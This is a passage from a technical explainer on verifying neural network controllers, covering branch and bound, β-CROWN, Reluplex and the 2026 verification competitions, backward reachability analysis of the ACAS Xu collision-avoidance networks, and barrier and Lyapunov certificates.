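Interval arithmetic can also prove the limit of 1.5 if the tool first splits the box at zero. Between 0 and 1, the second unit's input is never positive, so that unit outputs 0. The first unit outputs at most 1, so the sum is also at most 1. The same argument with the units swapped covers the range from $-1$ to 0.

Branch and bound automates this. The tool keeps a list of boxes and calculates a bound for each. It discards the boxes where the bound proves the property and splits the others. It also keeps looking for counterexamples, which are often easier to find in a small box.

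With the limit of 0.9, no amount of splitting can produce a proof, because the property is false. Suppose the first search missed the end points, and the tool now checks the midpoint of each box. The right half of the range goes as follows:

| Box | Upper bound | Output at midpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Proved |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 0.75 | Split |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.625 | Proved |
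| 0.75 to 1 | 1 | 0.875 | Split |
| 0.75 to 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.8125 | Proved |
| 0.875 to 1 | 1 | 0.9375 | Counterexample |

With several inputs, the tool has to choose which one to split. It can cut the longest side of the box, but a long side may hardly affect the output. Li and colleagues describe a rule that usually works better, which is to split the input with the largest value of

$$|a_i| \times (\text{width of the box along input } i)$$

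where $a_i$ is the input's coefficient in the linear bound. An input with coefficient 4 and width 0.1 scores 0.4, so the tool splits it before one with coefficient 0.5 and width 0.5, which scores 0.25.

Splitting also helps with requirements that allow alternatives. A verifier can prove property 3 in a box by finding one turn that scores better than "clear of conflict" throughout that box. A left turn may do this in one box and a right turn in another, even if neither does it everywhere.

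### Splitting the units

Splitting inputs works well for the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs. Halving the range of each input once makes 32 boxes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving each range once would make $2^{3072}$ boxes. For networks with many inputs, verifiers usually split on hidden units instead.

To split on a unit, the tool creates one branch in which the unit's input $z$ is at least zero and another in which it is at most zero. The ReLU is exactly linear in each branch, so it no longer adds approximation error. Once every unit is fixed, the branch contains only linear conditions, and a standard solver can check the property there exactly. With $n$ undecided units there are at most $2^n$ such branches, so the procedure must finish. Splitting inputs may never finish when the largest output exactly equals the limit, because the bound may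 stay slightly too high in every box around the input that produces that output.

A split on a unit usually cuts the box at an angle, so the branch is no longer a box. If the tool still calculates its bound over the whole box, it ignores the split's constraint on the input. In the small network, the first unit is active in the branch where $x \ge 0$. There, the first unit outputs $x$ and the second outputs at least 0, so $f(x) \ge x$. The minimum of this bound over the original box is $-1$, even though $x$ is never negative in the branch.

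β-CROWN adds the split condition to the bound. For any $\beta \ge 0$, the product $\beta x$ is never negative in this branch, so subtracting it keeps the bound correct:

$$f(x) \ge x - \beta x$$

With $\beta = 1$, the right-hand side is 0 everywhere, and the lower bound improves from $-1$ to 0. The tool tunes $\beta$ by gradient steps, as it does $\alpha$.

A more recent addition, Clip-and-Verify, removes the parts of a branch that the tool has already shown to be safe, so the tool doesn't have to keep or discard the whole branch. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a description of the technique by the α,β-CROWN team. The team reports that, on stability conditions for learned controllers, it can reduce both the problem size and the total running time by more than half.

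### Exact solving

An older approach translates the whole network into a problem for an exact solver. Mixed-integer programming handles linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input $z$ between $l$ and $u$ and output $y$, a variable $b$ that must be 0 or 1 records whether the unit is active:

$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge z, \quad y \le u\,b, \quad y \le z - l\,(1-b)$$

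The conditions force $y = z$ when $b = 1$ and $y = 0$ when $b = 0$. The solver then searches for a counterexample that satisfies all these conditions.

Solvers usually begin by letting $b$ take fractional values, which makes the problem much easier. With $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, the last two conditions become $y \le b$ and $y \le z + 1 - b$. Adding them gives

$$y \le \frac{z+1}{2}$$

This is the same line as in the linear bound, so on the small network the solver can prove the limit of 1.5 before it tries any whole-number values. Because wider limits make this line looser, α,β-CROWN calculates tight limits first when it uses mixed-integer programming, which it reserves for smaller networks.

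Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) is a second exact approach. Here, the solver combines logical case analysis with a method for linear arithmetic. It can represent a ReLU as "if $z \ge 0$ then $y = z$, otherwise $y = 0$" and explore the combinations of cases. When a combination leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies the choices that caused it and avoids repeating that combination.

Neither approach worked well on the ACAS Xu networks at first. Katz and colleagues gave four SMT solvers and the mixed-integer solver Gurobi four hours for each of eight simple queries, each about whether a certain score could reach a given value. Two of the SMT solvers answered none, and the other two answered two each. Gurobi answered three, each in about a second, but ran out of time whenever it had to split cases. The comparison may be unfair to Gurobi, because the encoding used a very large constant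 in place of each unit's actual limits.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution is easy to check. Finding a counterexample is in NP, because checking one only requires running the network. An NP-complete problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a method that solved it quickly in every case could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly.

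Katz and colleagues proved that finding counterexamples in ReLU networks is NP-complete by turning a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle consists of clauses such as "$p$ or $q$ or not $r$", and the task is to make all the clauses true at once. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause with terms $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$:

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)\big)$$

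If all three terms are 0, then $y = 0$. If at least one is 1, then $y = 1$. The network computes "not $r$" as $1 - r$ and adds the results of all $n$ clauses. The sum can reach $n$ exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that can decide whether the sum reaches $n$ can also solve the puzzle.

The inputs also have to be 0 or 1, but a verifier's input box allows every value in between. To exclude those values, the property can require $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ to be zero, which for $x$ between 0 and 1 is true only at the two ends. Katz and colleagues use a different expression that, as printed, also allows values in the middle such as 0.5, but replacing it with this one repairs the proof.

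NP-completeness means that every known complete verifier takes exponential time on some networks. Each undecided unit can double the number of branches, so 10 units can give about a thousand branches and 50 can give about $10^{15}$. A particular network, or even a typical one, may be much easier. VNN-COMP 2026 included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them.

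In practice, a verifier's running time is hard to predict. One network can take a second to verify and another of the same size a week, and engineers seldom know in advance which will take longer. Every run therefore has a time limit, so even a verifier that is complete in theory can stop without an answer.

### Reluplex, the first verifier to handle ACAS Xu

Before 2017, dedicated tools could verify networks with about 10 to 20 hidden units. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published that year, handled an ACAS Xu network with 300. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear equations and inequalities, and delays splitting for as long as possible.

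Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, $z$ for its input and $y$ for its output, and lets $y$ temporarily differ from $\max(0, z)$. Suppose it searches for an input at which the small network's output is at least 0.95, which would break the limit of 0.9. All variables start at zero. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.95 and raises the first unit's output $y_1$ to match. The unit's input $z_1$ is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to 0.95, which raises $x$ to 0.95 too. The second unit's input becomes $-0.95$, and its output correctly stays at 0. All the conditions now hold, so Reluplex has found the counterexample $x = 0.95$ without splitting.

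Repairs cannot succeed if the target is above 1.5. For example, setting $y_1 = 1$ and $y_2 = 0.5$ reaches 1.5, but $y_1 = 1$ requires $x = 1$ and $y_2 = 0.5$ requires $x = -0.5$, so fixing one unit breaks the other. After repairing the same unit five times, Reluplex splits on it, and the simplex method can then show that neither branch has a solution.

Reluplex also keeps tightening the limits on each variable, which can fix other units as active or inactive without a split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to fix all the others. For the 41 networks on which Reluplex proved property 1, the deepest chain averaged 47 splits. A full search to that depth would have about $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ branches, but Reluplex needed about 37,000 splits per network.

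Reluplex answered all eight queries from the solver comparison in between 2 and 93 seconds. The ten safety properties took much longer. Checking property 6 on one network took 50 hours. Finding the counterexample to property 8 took 11 hours, and it confirmed a disagreement between the network and the table that had already shown up in simulations.

Where the SMT solvers and Gurobi failed in the comparison, they had reached its four-hour limit. Reluplex also timed out, on property 1 for four networks and on property 7, but Katz and colleagues do not state the time limit for those runs. It was presumably much longer than four hours, since the run on property 6 lasted more than two days. In both cases, a timeout leaves open whether the property is true.

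### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP 2026 used the same 45 networks and ten properties. Properties 1 to 4 applied to all 45 networks, and the other six applied to one network each. Ladner and colleagues report 186 instances, each pairing one network with one property, and a time limit of 116 seconds per instance. The total was just under six hours, the competition's usual limit for one benchmark.

Three tools settled all 186 instances: α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT. They proved 139 and found counterexamples for 47. The table compares Vibecheck's times, which exclude about two seconds of start-up, with those of Reluplex:

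| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | Vibecheck, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proved for 41 networks, 2.7 hours each on average; 4 timeouts | Proved for all 45, 3.3 to 5.4 seconds each |
| 5 | Proved, 5.4 hours | Proved, 5.9 seconds |
| 6 | Proved, 50 hours | Proved, 8.4 seconds |
| 7 | Timeout | Counterexample, 1.5 seconds |
| 8 | Counterexample, 11 hours | Counterexample, 1.3 seconds |
| 9 | Proved, 28 hours | Proved, 4.8 seconds |
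| 10 | Proved, 5.5 hours | Proved, 4.6 seconds |

Vibecheck ran on a graphics processor, which accounts for some of the improvement. α,β-CROWN was even faster on properties 7 and 8, finding counterexamples in under 0.4 seconds after startup. The counterexample to property 7 is an unnecessary sharp turn.

The published results number the instances but don't name the properties, so the table assumes the instances are ordered by property and then by network. The counterexamples support this assumption. Properties 3 and 4 each have three, one on each of the three networks that Katz and colleagues had excluded, so these six are not evidence of a fault.

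Property 2 accounts for 39 of the remaining 41 counterexamples. Of those 39, 34 are on the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tested with Reluplex, for which they had reported 35 counterexamples. In 2026, several tools proved the property for two of the 36 networks, while Reluplex had proved it for only one, so one of the Reluplex counterexamples was probably wrong.

The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for a timeout, and it lost 150 points for a wrong answer. Guessing would raise a tool's score on average only if more than 15 in 16 guesses were right. When two tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to supply a valid counterexample. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100, so the highest possible total was 2,400.

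| Tool | Score | Instances settled |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 |

α,β-CROWN settled about 94% of the instances. Its total score was nearly 98% of the maximum, but that score measures its performance relative to the other tools, not the share of instances it settled.

Vibecheck was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning created by directing an AI in ordinary language. It combines established techniques, including zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and adjustable slopes like those of α-CROWN, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that they think may be new. It came second out of 13 tools and had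 no wrong answers in the regular track. This suggests that AI can now help a small team build a competitive verifier quickly, although Bak had already led the development of another verifier, nnenum.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, runs a gradient search and calculates linear bounds with adjustable slopes but never splits, so its results show how much splitting contributes. On the ACAS Xu benchmark it found 38 of the 47 counterexamples but only 54 of the 139 proofs. Across the regular track it found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. Most counterexamples in these benchmarks are easy to find, but most proofs require more than a single round of bounds.

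### Networks that remain hard

Networks larger than those of ACAS Xu are often harder to verify, but size is a poor guide to difficulty:

| Network | Parameters | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
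| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

α,β-CROWN settled every instance for the largest network in the table. Some of the VGG-16 properties change only a single pixel, which leaves most hidden units fixed as active or inactive. The number of undecided units matters more than the total number of units. One benchmark, ReLUSplitter, makes this point directly by rewriting networks so that they compute the same function with more undecided units. PyRAT, which settled every ACAS Xu instance, managed only 94 of the 120 instances in that benchmark, some of which came from ACAS Xu.

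Verification also depends on the type of network. Vision transformers multiply input-dependent quantities together and use exponential functions, and straight lines fit these operations less closely than they fit a ReLU. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, but the benchmark excluded most cases with counterexamples, so false proofs might go unnoticed.

The traffic-sign networks replace ReLUs with a function that jumps between $-1$ and 1. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so gradients give little guidance in a search for counterexamples, and straight-line bounds on the function are loose around the jump. α,β-CROWN settled 36 instances, all by finding counterexamples, and no tool proved any property of these networks.

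Even networks trained to be easy to verify can be difficult. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 properties for six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. The competition used 60 of these properties, deliberately including many hard ones, and the best tool settled 38 of them.

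## From single outputs to whole trajectories

An open-loop property restricts one output at a time, but a collision results from a sequence of outputs. Suppose an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the ownship, and the specification forbids "clear of conflict". A controller that alternates every second between advising a weak left turn and a weak right turn always meets this requirement, and every network involved passes its check. But the ownship's heading swings between 0 and 1.5 degrees. At 1,000 feet per second, the ownship moves about 130 feet sideways in 10 seconds, less than the 500 feet it needs to avoid a near mid-air collision. A steady weak left turn would have moved it 1,300 feet.

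Engineers could add a rule against reversing a turn, but a reversal is sometimes the right response, depending on the speeds and positions of both aircraft. A proof that rules out collisions has to include the plant as well as the network.

### Forward from the starting states

Forward reachability analysis starts with all permitted starting states and calculates where the system can be after each step. The exact set of states reachable after $t$ steps, $X_t$, usually has a complicated shape, so tools calculate a simpler set $\hat X_t$ that contains it. If no $\hat X_t$ overlaps the unsafe states, the system is safe up to the last step calculated. An overlap is inconclusive because it may lie entirely outside $X_t$.

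The sets $\hat X_t$ tend to grow too large as the steps accumulate. One cause is that a tool loses the connection between the state and the action. Take a system with

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t, \qquad u_t = -0.5\,x_t, \qquad -1 \le x_0 \le 1$$

The state halves at every step. But a tool that analyses the controller separately gives only a range for $u_0$, from $-0.5$ to $0.5$. Adding this to the range of $x_0$ gives a range from $-1.5$ to $1.5$ for $x_1$. After 10 steps, the tool's limit on the size of the state is about 58, while the true limit is about 0.001.

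Another cause is that the tool's shapes fit the real sets poorly. Suppose the plant rotates its two-dimensional state by 45 degrees at every step, and the tool stores only upright boxes. A square becomes a diamond, and the smallest upright box around the diamond is $\sqrt 2$ times as wide as the square. After eight steps the real square is back where it started, but the tool's box is 16 times as wide.

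Tools can avoid the first problem by expressing later states as functions of the starting state. In the example above, this gives $x_1 = 0.5x_0$ with no error. Akinwande and colleagues built a tool, CLIPPER, that joins the controller and the plant at every step into one large graph, then applies bound propagation to the whole graph. If the bounds are too loose, it can split a hidden unit or the range of a state, including an intermediate state. With 96 pieces in each case, splitting intermediate states gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states, but took about 15 to 25% longer.

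Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP, an annual competition that includes a category for neural network control systems. They replaced each continuous plant with a version that moves in time steps. CLIPPER proved six of the eight specifications that hold and calculated reachable sets for the four that fail. The next best tool, CORA, handled eight of the 12 problems, but its sets were often tighter than CLIPPER's. CLIPPER stores boxes with sides parallel to the axes, which fit loosely when the motion rotates the set, while CORA's shapes can rotate with the set.

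### What closed-loop tools proved in 2026

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the competition's latest results, from July 2026. Four tools worked on 12 benchmarks, some of which have several variants:

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 5 | 1 | 0 |

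The tools attempted different sets of problems, so these counts do not rank them. One of CORA's 14 proofs, for balancing a pole on a cart, covers starting ranges only 40% as wide as the benchmark requires. The count for immrax includes a problem that the report's table lists as refuted but its text describes as verified.

The controllers are small, with at most a thousand units and five hidden layers, but some are still hard to verify. In one benchmark, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) has to reach a target height and stay there. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and had to divide the starting states into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach succeeded only with starting ranges one-hundredth as wide.

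No tool proved the full specification for one spacecraft docking with another, which sets a speed limit that depends on the distance between them. Simulated flights looked stable, but the reachable set CORA computed grew too large to be useful. JuliaReach found a proof after halving the range of starting velocities.

The way engineers train a controller can greatly affect how long CORA takes to analyze it. One benchmark, in which a robot has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, includes two controllers with the same architecture. CORA needed 412 seconds for the one trained in the ordinary way and 2.3 seconds for the one trained on sets of states instead of single states.

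A proof applies to a particular control loop, including how often the controller updates its action. Three tools proved the specification for a pendulum whose controller updates every 0.05 seconds. immrax assumes continuous updates, and under that assumption the same network breaks the specification.

One benchmark is a closed-loop version of VerticalCAS, the open collision-avoidance system that gives climb and descent advisories. The ownship starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and descends at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. For the next ten seconds, it must stay more than 100 feet from the intruder's altitude. Most advisories let the pilot choose among three accelerations. Some tools simplify this by always taking the middle one or always taking the worst one. With the middle choice, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the two slower descents were safe and the two faster ones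 were unsafe. With the worst choice, they could prove only the slowest descent safe.

But for the two faster descents, the failures reveal nothing about the networks. The strongest acceleration that any advisory allows is a third of gravity, or about 10.7 feet per second squared. If the ownship starts 129 feet above the intruder, descends at 25.5 feet per second and pulls up that hard from the first moment, the gap after two seconds is

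$$129 - 2 \times 25.5 + \tfrac12 \times 10.73 \times 2^2 \approx 99.5 \text{ ft}$$

No controller could have met the requirement from this start, and the gap is even smaller at 28.5 feet per second. The failure at 22.5 feet per second is more informative, because the hardest pull-up would have kept the aircraft 105 feet apart. That violation is not a collision, since the aircraft are at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally.

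### Backward from a collision

Forward reachability is a poor fit for ACAS Xu. An encounter can begin in any direction, with any heading and a wide range of speeds, and most encounters never bring the aircraft close together. Earlier forward analyses covered only particular scenarios with small sets of starting states. Bak and Tran instead worked backward from every possible collision to find which earlier states could have led to it.

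The analysis assumes ideal conditions. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the ownship also keeps a constant speed and follows every advisory immediately and exactly, and the sensors make no errors. Real conditions are much harder, so safety under these assumptions is a minimum requirement. Any collision that occurs under them cannot be due to sensor noise or a slow pilot.

An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. It ends in a near mid-air collision if they come within 500 feet horizontally while the time until they lose vertical separation is zero. Bak and Tran consider two cases. In level flight, the aircraft stay at the same height. With vertical motion, the time until they lose vertical separation falls by one second at every step.

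Bak and Tran divided the states into small cells and rounded every state to a fixed point in its cell before running the network. All states in a cell then get the same advisory, so running the network once finds the advisory for the whole cell. The method doesn't analyse the network's layers, so it works for a network of any size or type. Only the controller's input is rounded, and the aircraft still move from their exact positions.

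The first grid had cells of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. To avoid checking the same collision from several directions, Bak and Tran always placed the intruder at the origin, flying east. The number of partitions of the unsafe states was then

$$4 \times 11 \times 12 \times 240 \times 5 \times 2 = 1{,}267{,}200$$

The factors are the cells for the ownship's position, its speed, the intruder's speed and the ownship's heading, then the five previous advisories and the two kinds of flight. For each partition, the search works as follows:

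1. Take the set of states and the advisory that led into it.
2. Run the plant backwards for one second under that advisory. The motion is linear for a fixed advisory, so this step is exact.
3. Find the cells that overlap the resulting set. Run the network on each, once for every possible earlier advisory, and keep the cells where it gives the advisory from step 1.
4. If a remaining cell lies entirely beyond 60,760 feet, report a path from a valid start to a collision. Otherwise, repeat the procedure from the remaining cells. If there are none, the partition is safe.

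A path found this way shows only that the rounded system is unsafe. Bak and Tran therefore took a starting point from each path and ran the original networks from it, without rounding. If the aircraft still collided, they had a real counterexample; otherwise, they could make the cells smaller and try again. They proved that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original one.

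With the first grid, the search usually found a collision in the original system within a minute. The paper gives details of four collisions, including two from later searches over restricted speeds:

| Flight | Ownship's speed | Intruder's speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | The ownship turned as soon as the intruder was in range, but too slowly |
| Level | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | The ownship turned back into the intruder's path |
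| Vertical motion | 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | The ownship kept turning right in the last few seconds |
| Level | 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | The advisory switched from weak left to strong right when an angle wrapped |

In the first case, the system might need a longer range to react earlier. Bak and Tran also suggest adding a "do not turn" advisory, because "clear of conflict" leaves the ownship free to manoeuvre.

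The second case is more worrying. The intruder approached from behind, and the ownship had already cleared the intruder's path. The published starting state implies that the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if neither had turned. But when the intruder was about 54,500 feet away, the system advised a weak right turn. It kept the ownship turning right for almost a minute, until the two aircraft were 254 feet apart.

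The third case is a marginal violation, with a final distance of 498.5 feet. The fourth encounter lasts 159 seconds, and the switch comes shortly before the collision. Bak and Tran think the angle wrap is a likely cause.

Since many of the collisions involved a slow ownship, Bak and Tran tried limiting its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They used cells of 250 feet and 50 feet per second, which gave 3.7 million cases. They proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. When they tried speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found the third collision in the table.

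This proof does not cover the original networks, which can give a different advisory from the rounded system within the same cell. Engineers could solve this by including the rounding in the controller they deploy, though this would probably reduce performance slightly. The proof also checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 1,200 feet per second, get 2,400 feet closer in that time, so they could pass through the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone between checks. Bak and Tran say that standard methods, which enlarge the sets slightly to cover the time between steps, could extend the analysis to continuous time, but the counterexamples are valid with or without this extension.

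The backward search was also much faster than earlier forward work. Julian and Kochenderfer's forward method took 227 processor hours to prove safety for their simpler HorizontalCAS networks, with both aircraft at fixed speeds. Bak and Tran fixed the same speeds and proved the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in 60.6 seconds, or at most about 2.2 processor hours on their server. However, the forward method can allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and pilot delay, while the backward search assumes there are none.

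### Simulation and the relative measure of risk

Bak and Tran simulated the original networks under the same ideal assumptions to find out whether ordinary testing would have revealed the same problems. They drew the starting distance, angles and speeds uniformly at random, and ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for each kind of flight.

| | Level flight | Vertical motion |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of unsafe runs per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
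| Fastest ownship in an unsafe run, simulation | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in a collision from the backward search | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

In level flight, about one run in 88,000 was unsafe, so simulation alone would soon have shown that the system can fail. With vertical motion, the rate was about one in 21 million, because an unsafe run also requires the aircraft to reach the same height at the right moment. Neither figure estimates the risk in service, because real traffic does not follow a uniform distribution.

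Simulation did not reveal the full range of conditions in which the system fails. The unsafe runs in level flight typically involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, with average speeds of 133 and 998 feet per second. In 150 million simulated level-flight runs, no intruder slower than 927.6 feet per second collided with the ownship, but the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390.1 feet per second. An engineer who relied on the simulations might have concluded that slow intruders were harmless.

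Bak and Tran also criticise the usual measure of success for these systems, which compares the number of near collisions in simulations with and without the system. Suppose 100 simulated encounters end in a collision without the system and 10 do with it. The system may have prevented 90 collisions and caused none, or prevented 97 and caused seven. The measure is the same in both cases, but in the second the system endangered seven aircraft that would have been safe without it, as in the encounter where the ownship turned back into the intruder's path.

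There are still good reasons to use the relative measure. No system can stop a fast, hostile intruder, so none would meet a standard of no collisions, and that standard couldn't be used to choose between them. Someone deciding whether to install the system in the example needs to know that it reduces collisions from 100 to 10. Rejecting it because it causes seven of those 10 would allow the 97 it prevents. Simulations can also include sensor noise and realistic manoeuvres, which the backward search leaves out.

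But noise makes the cause of a collision harder to identify. Bak and Tran point out that the collision rate Julian and colleagues estimated with sensor noise does not separate collisions caused by the noise from those caused by the system itself. The relative measure is the right one for deciding whether to install a system, but it does not help engineers find what to repair. Testers could get some of that information from the same simulations by running every encounter with and without the system and separately counting the collisions that occur only with it.

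### Safety without a time limit

An encounter between two aircraft is over within a few minutes, but a car's cruise control may run for hours. Forward reachability proves safety only up to a chosen step, and over-approximation usually prevents tools from pushing that step very far. *Vancomycert*, a 2026 case study of a drug-delivery system, describes this as a fundamental limit of such tools and attributes it to approximation errors that compound from step to step.

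Engineers can avoid the limit by finding a set of states that the system never leaves. Consider

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.1\,f(x_t)$$

where $f$ is a neural network and the safe states are those from $-1$ to $1$. Li and colleagues use a system of this form in their α,β-CROWN tutorial. Suppose a verifier proves that

$$|x + 0.1 f(x)| \le 1 \quad \text{for every } x \in [-1, 1]$$

A safe set is invariant if a system that starts anywhere in it is still there after one step. The same then holds for every later step, so the system stays safe forever. Proving invariance takes only one bounded-input check, on a formula that contains both the network and the plant. Errors do not build up, because the check covers a single step from the same set.

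The condition is equivalent to

$$-10(1+x) \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; 10(1-x)$$

In the middle of the range, at $x = 0$, the network can output anything from $-10$ to $10$. At $x = 0.9$ its output must not exceed 1, and at $x = 1$ it must not be positive. A network with $f(1) = 0.05$ fails the check, because it moves the state from 1 to 1.005. An error of this size would hardly affect the average loss, and at $x = 0$ it would be harmless.

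If the system can start at 1, this is a real violation. But suppose it always starts between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, and the same network outputs $f(x) = -0.2x$ whenever $x$ is between $-0.8$ and $0.8$. The next state is then $0.98x$, so the interval from $-0.8$ to $0.8$ is invariant. It contains every starting state and lies inside the safe set, which proves the system safe despite the fault at 1. Engineers therefore have to find a suitable invariant set, which need not be the whole safe set.

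### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

With several variables, a simple box is rarely invariant. Suppose a car is $p$ metres behind another car, which keeps a constant speed, and is closing the gap at $v$ metres per second. A box that allows every $p$ from 0 to 100 and every $v$ from 0 to 20 includes $p = 1$ and $v = 20$, where the car will crash whatever its controller does. An invariant set has to exclude high closing speeds at short distances, so its boundary is curved.

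A barrier function $h$ describes such a set. It is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. If the car can brake at up to $B$ metres per second squared, it needs $v^2/2B$ metres to stop closing in, so a natural choice is

$$h(p, v) = p - \frac{v^2}{2B}$$

For a plant that moves continuously, the set is invariant if, at every state where $h \ge 0$,

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

for some positive constant $\alpha$. On the boundary, where $h = 0$, the value of $h$ must not fall. Further inside it may fall, but only at a rate proportional to the remaining margin.

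With $B = 5$, a car that is 50 m behind and closing at 20 m/s has $h = 50 - 40 = 10$ and $dh/dt = -v(1 + a/B) = -20(1 + a/5)$, where $a$ is its acceleration. With $\alpha = 1$, the condition requires $a \le -2.5$, so the controller has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. At a gap of 40 m and the same speed, $h$ is zero and the car has to brake as hard as it can.

To prove the condition for a learned controller, engineers substitute the network's output for $a$ and run a verifier on the result. α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes, so Li and colleagues draw a box around the curved set. They use the verifier to prove that every state in the box either meets the condition or has $h < 0$. States outside the set have $h < 0$, so they cannot make the proof fail.

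Li and colleagues also describe control barrier functions, which require only that each state has some permitted action that meets the condition. Finding one shows that a safe controller exists, but not that a particular network is safe.

A Lyapunov function $V$ proves a stronger result, which is that the system settles at a target state. $V$ is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If $g(x)$ is the next state, the requirement is

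$$V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x)$$

for some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. $V$ then shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at every step, so the state approaches the target. For the system with next state $0.98x$ and $V(x) = x^2$, the next value is about $0.96V(x)$, which meets the requirement with $\kappa = 0.039$.

The requirement often fails far from the target, so trying to prove it over a whole box of states often fails, even when a valid region exists inside the box. Engineers therefore prove it only where $V(x)$ is below some level $\rho$. The verifier checks that every state in the box either has $V(x) \ge \rho$ or meets the requirement and stays in the box at the next step. Any trajectory that starts in the box with $V$ below $\rho$ then remains in that region and converges.

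The same idea works with disturbances such as gusts of wind. Suppose a disturbance can add at most $\nu$ to $V$ at every step. If $V$ is at most $\rho$ now, its next value is at most

$$(1-\kappa)\rho + \nu$$

This is no greater than $\rho$ if $\nu \le \kappa\rho$. The system then stays in the region, though it may never settle exactly at the target. With $\rho = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, it stays in the region if the disturbances add up to at most 0.1 per step.

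For more complicated plants, engineers seldom know a suitable $h$ or $V$ in advance, so they often train the controller together with a second network that serves as $h$ or $V$. In one approach, they search for counterexamples to the required condition and add them to the training data. In another, called certified training, the loss includes the verifier's bounds, so training directly improves the bounds that the proof depends on. In the one numerical comparison in the tutorial by Li and colleagues, which used a simulated quadrotor moving in two dimensions, certified training produced a model that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. The comparison did not measure how safely the two models fly.

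### Control envelopes

For some systems, control engineers have already proved which actions are safe. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduces VerSAILLE, a method that applies these proofs to neural networks. It starts from a control envelope, a rule that specifies the permitted actions in every state without choosing between them. The proof that the envelope is safe uses differential dynamic logic, which can express programs that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. Software called KeYmaera X checks the proof.

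The car from the barrier example shows what an envelope looks like. Suppose the controller chooses an acceleration $a$ once every $T$ seconds. While the car is still closing in, an action is safe if full braking can prevent a collision afterwards:

$$p - vT - \tfrac12 aT^2 \;>\; \frac{(v + aT)^2}{2B}$$

With $p = 50$, $v = 20$, $B = 5$ and $T = 1$, the envelope forbids the car from keeping its speed, because after a second it would be 30 m behind and need 40 m to stop. Braking at 3 m/s² is allowed, since the car would then be 31.5 m behind and need only 28.9 m. The minimum braking allowed is about 2.4 m/s². A network can brake harder than that, for instance to balance comfort against speed, and the proof of safety still applies.

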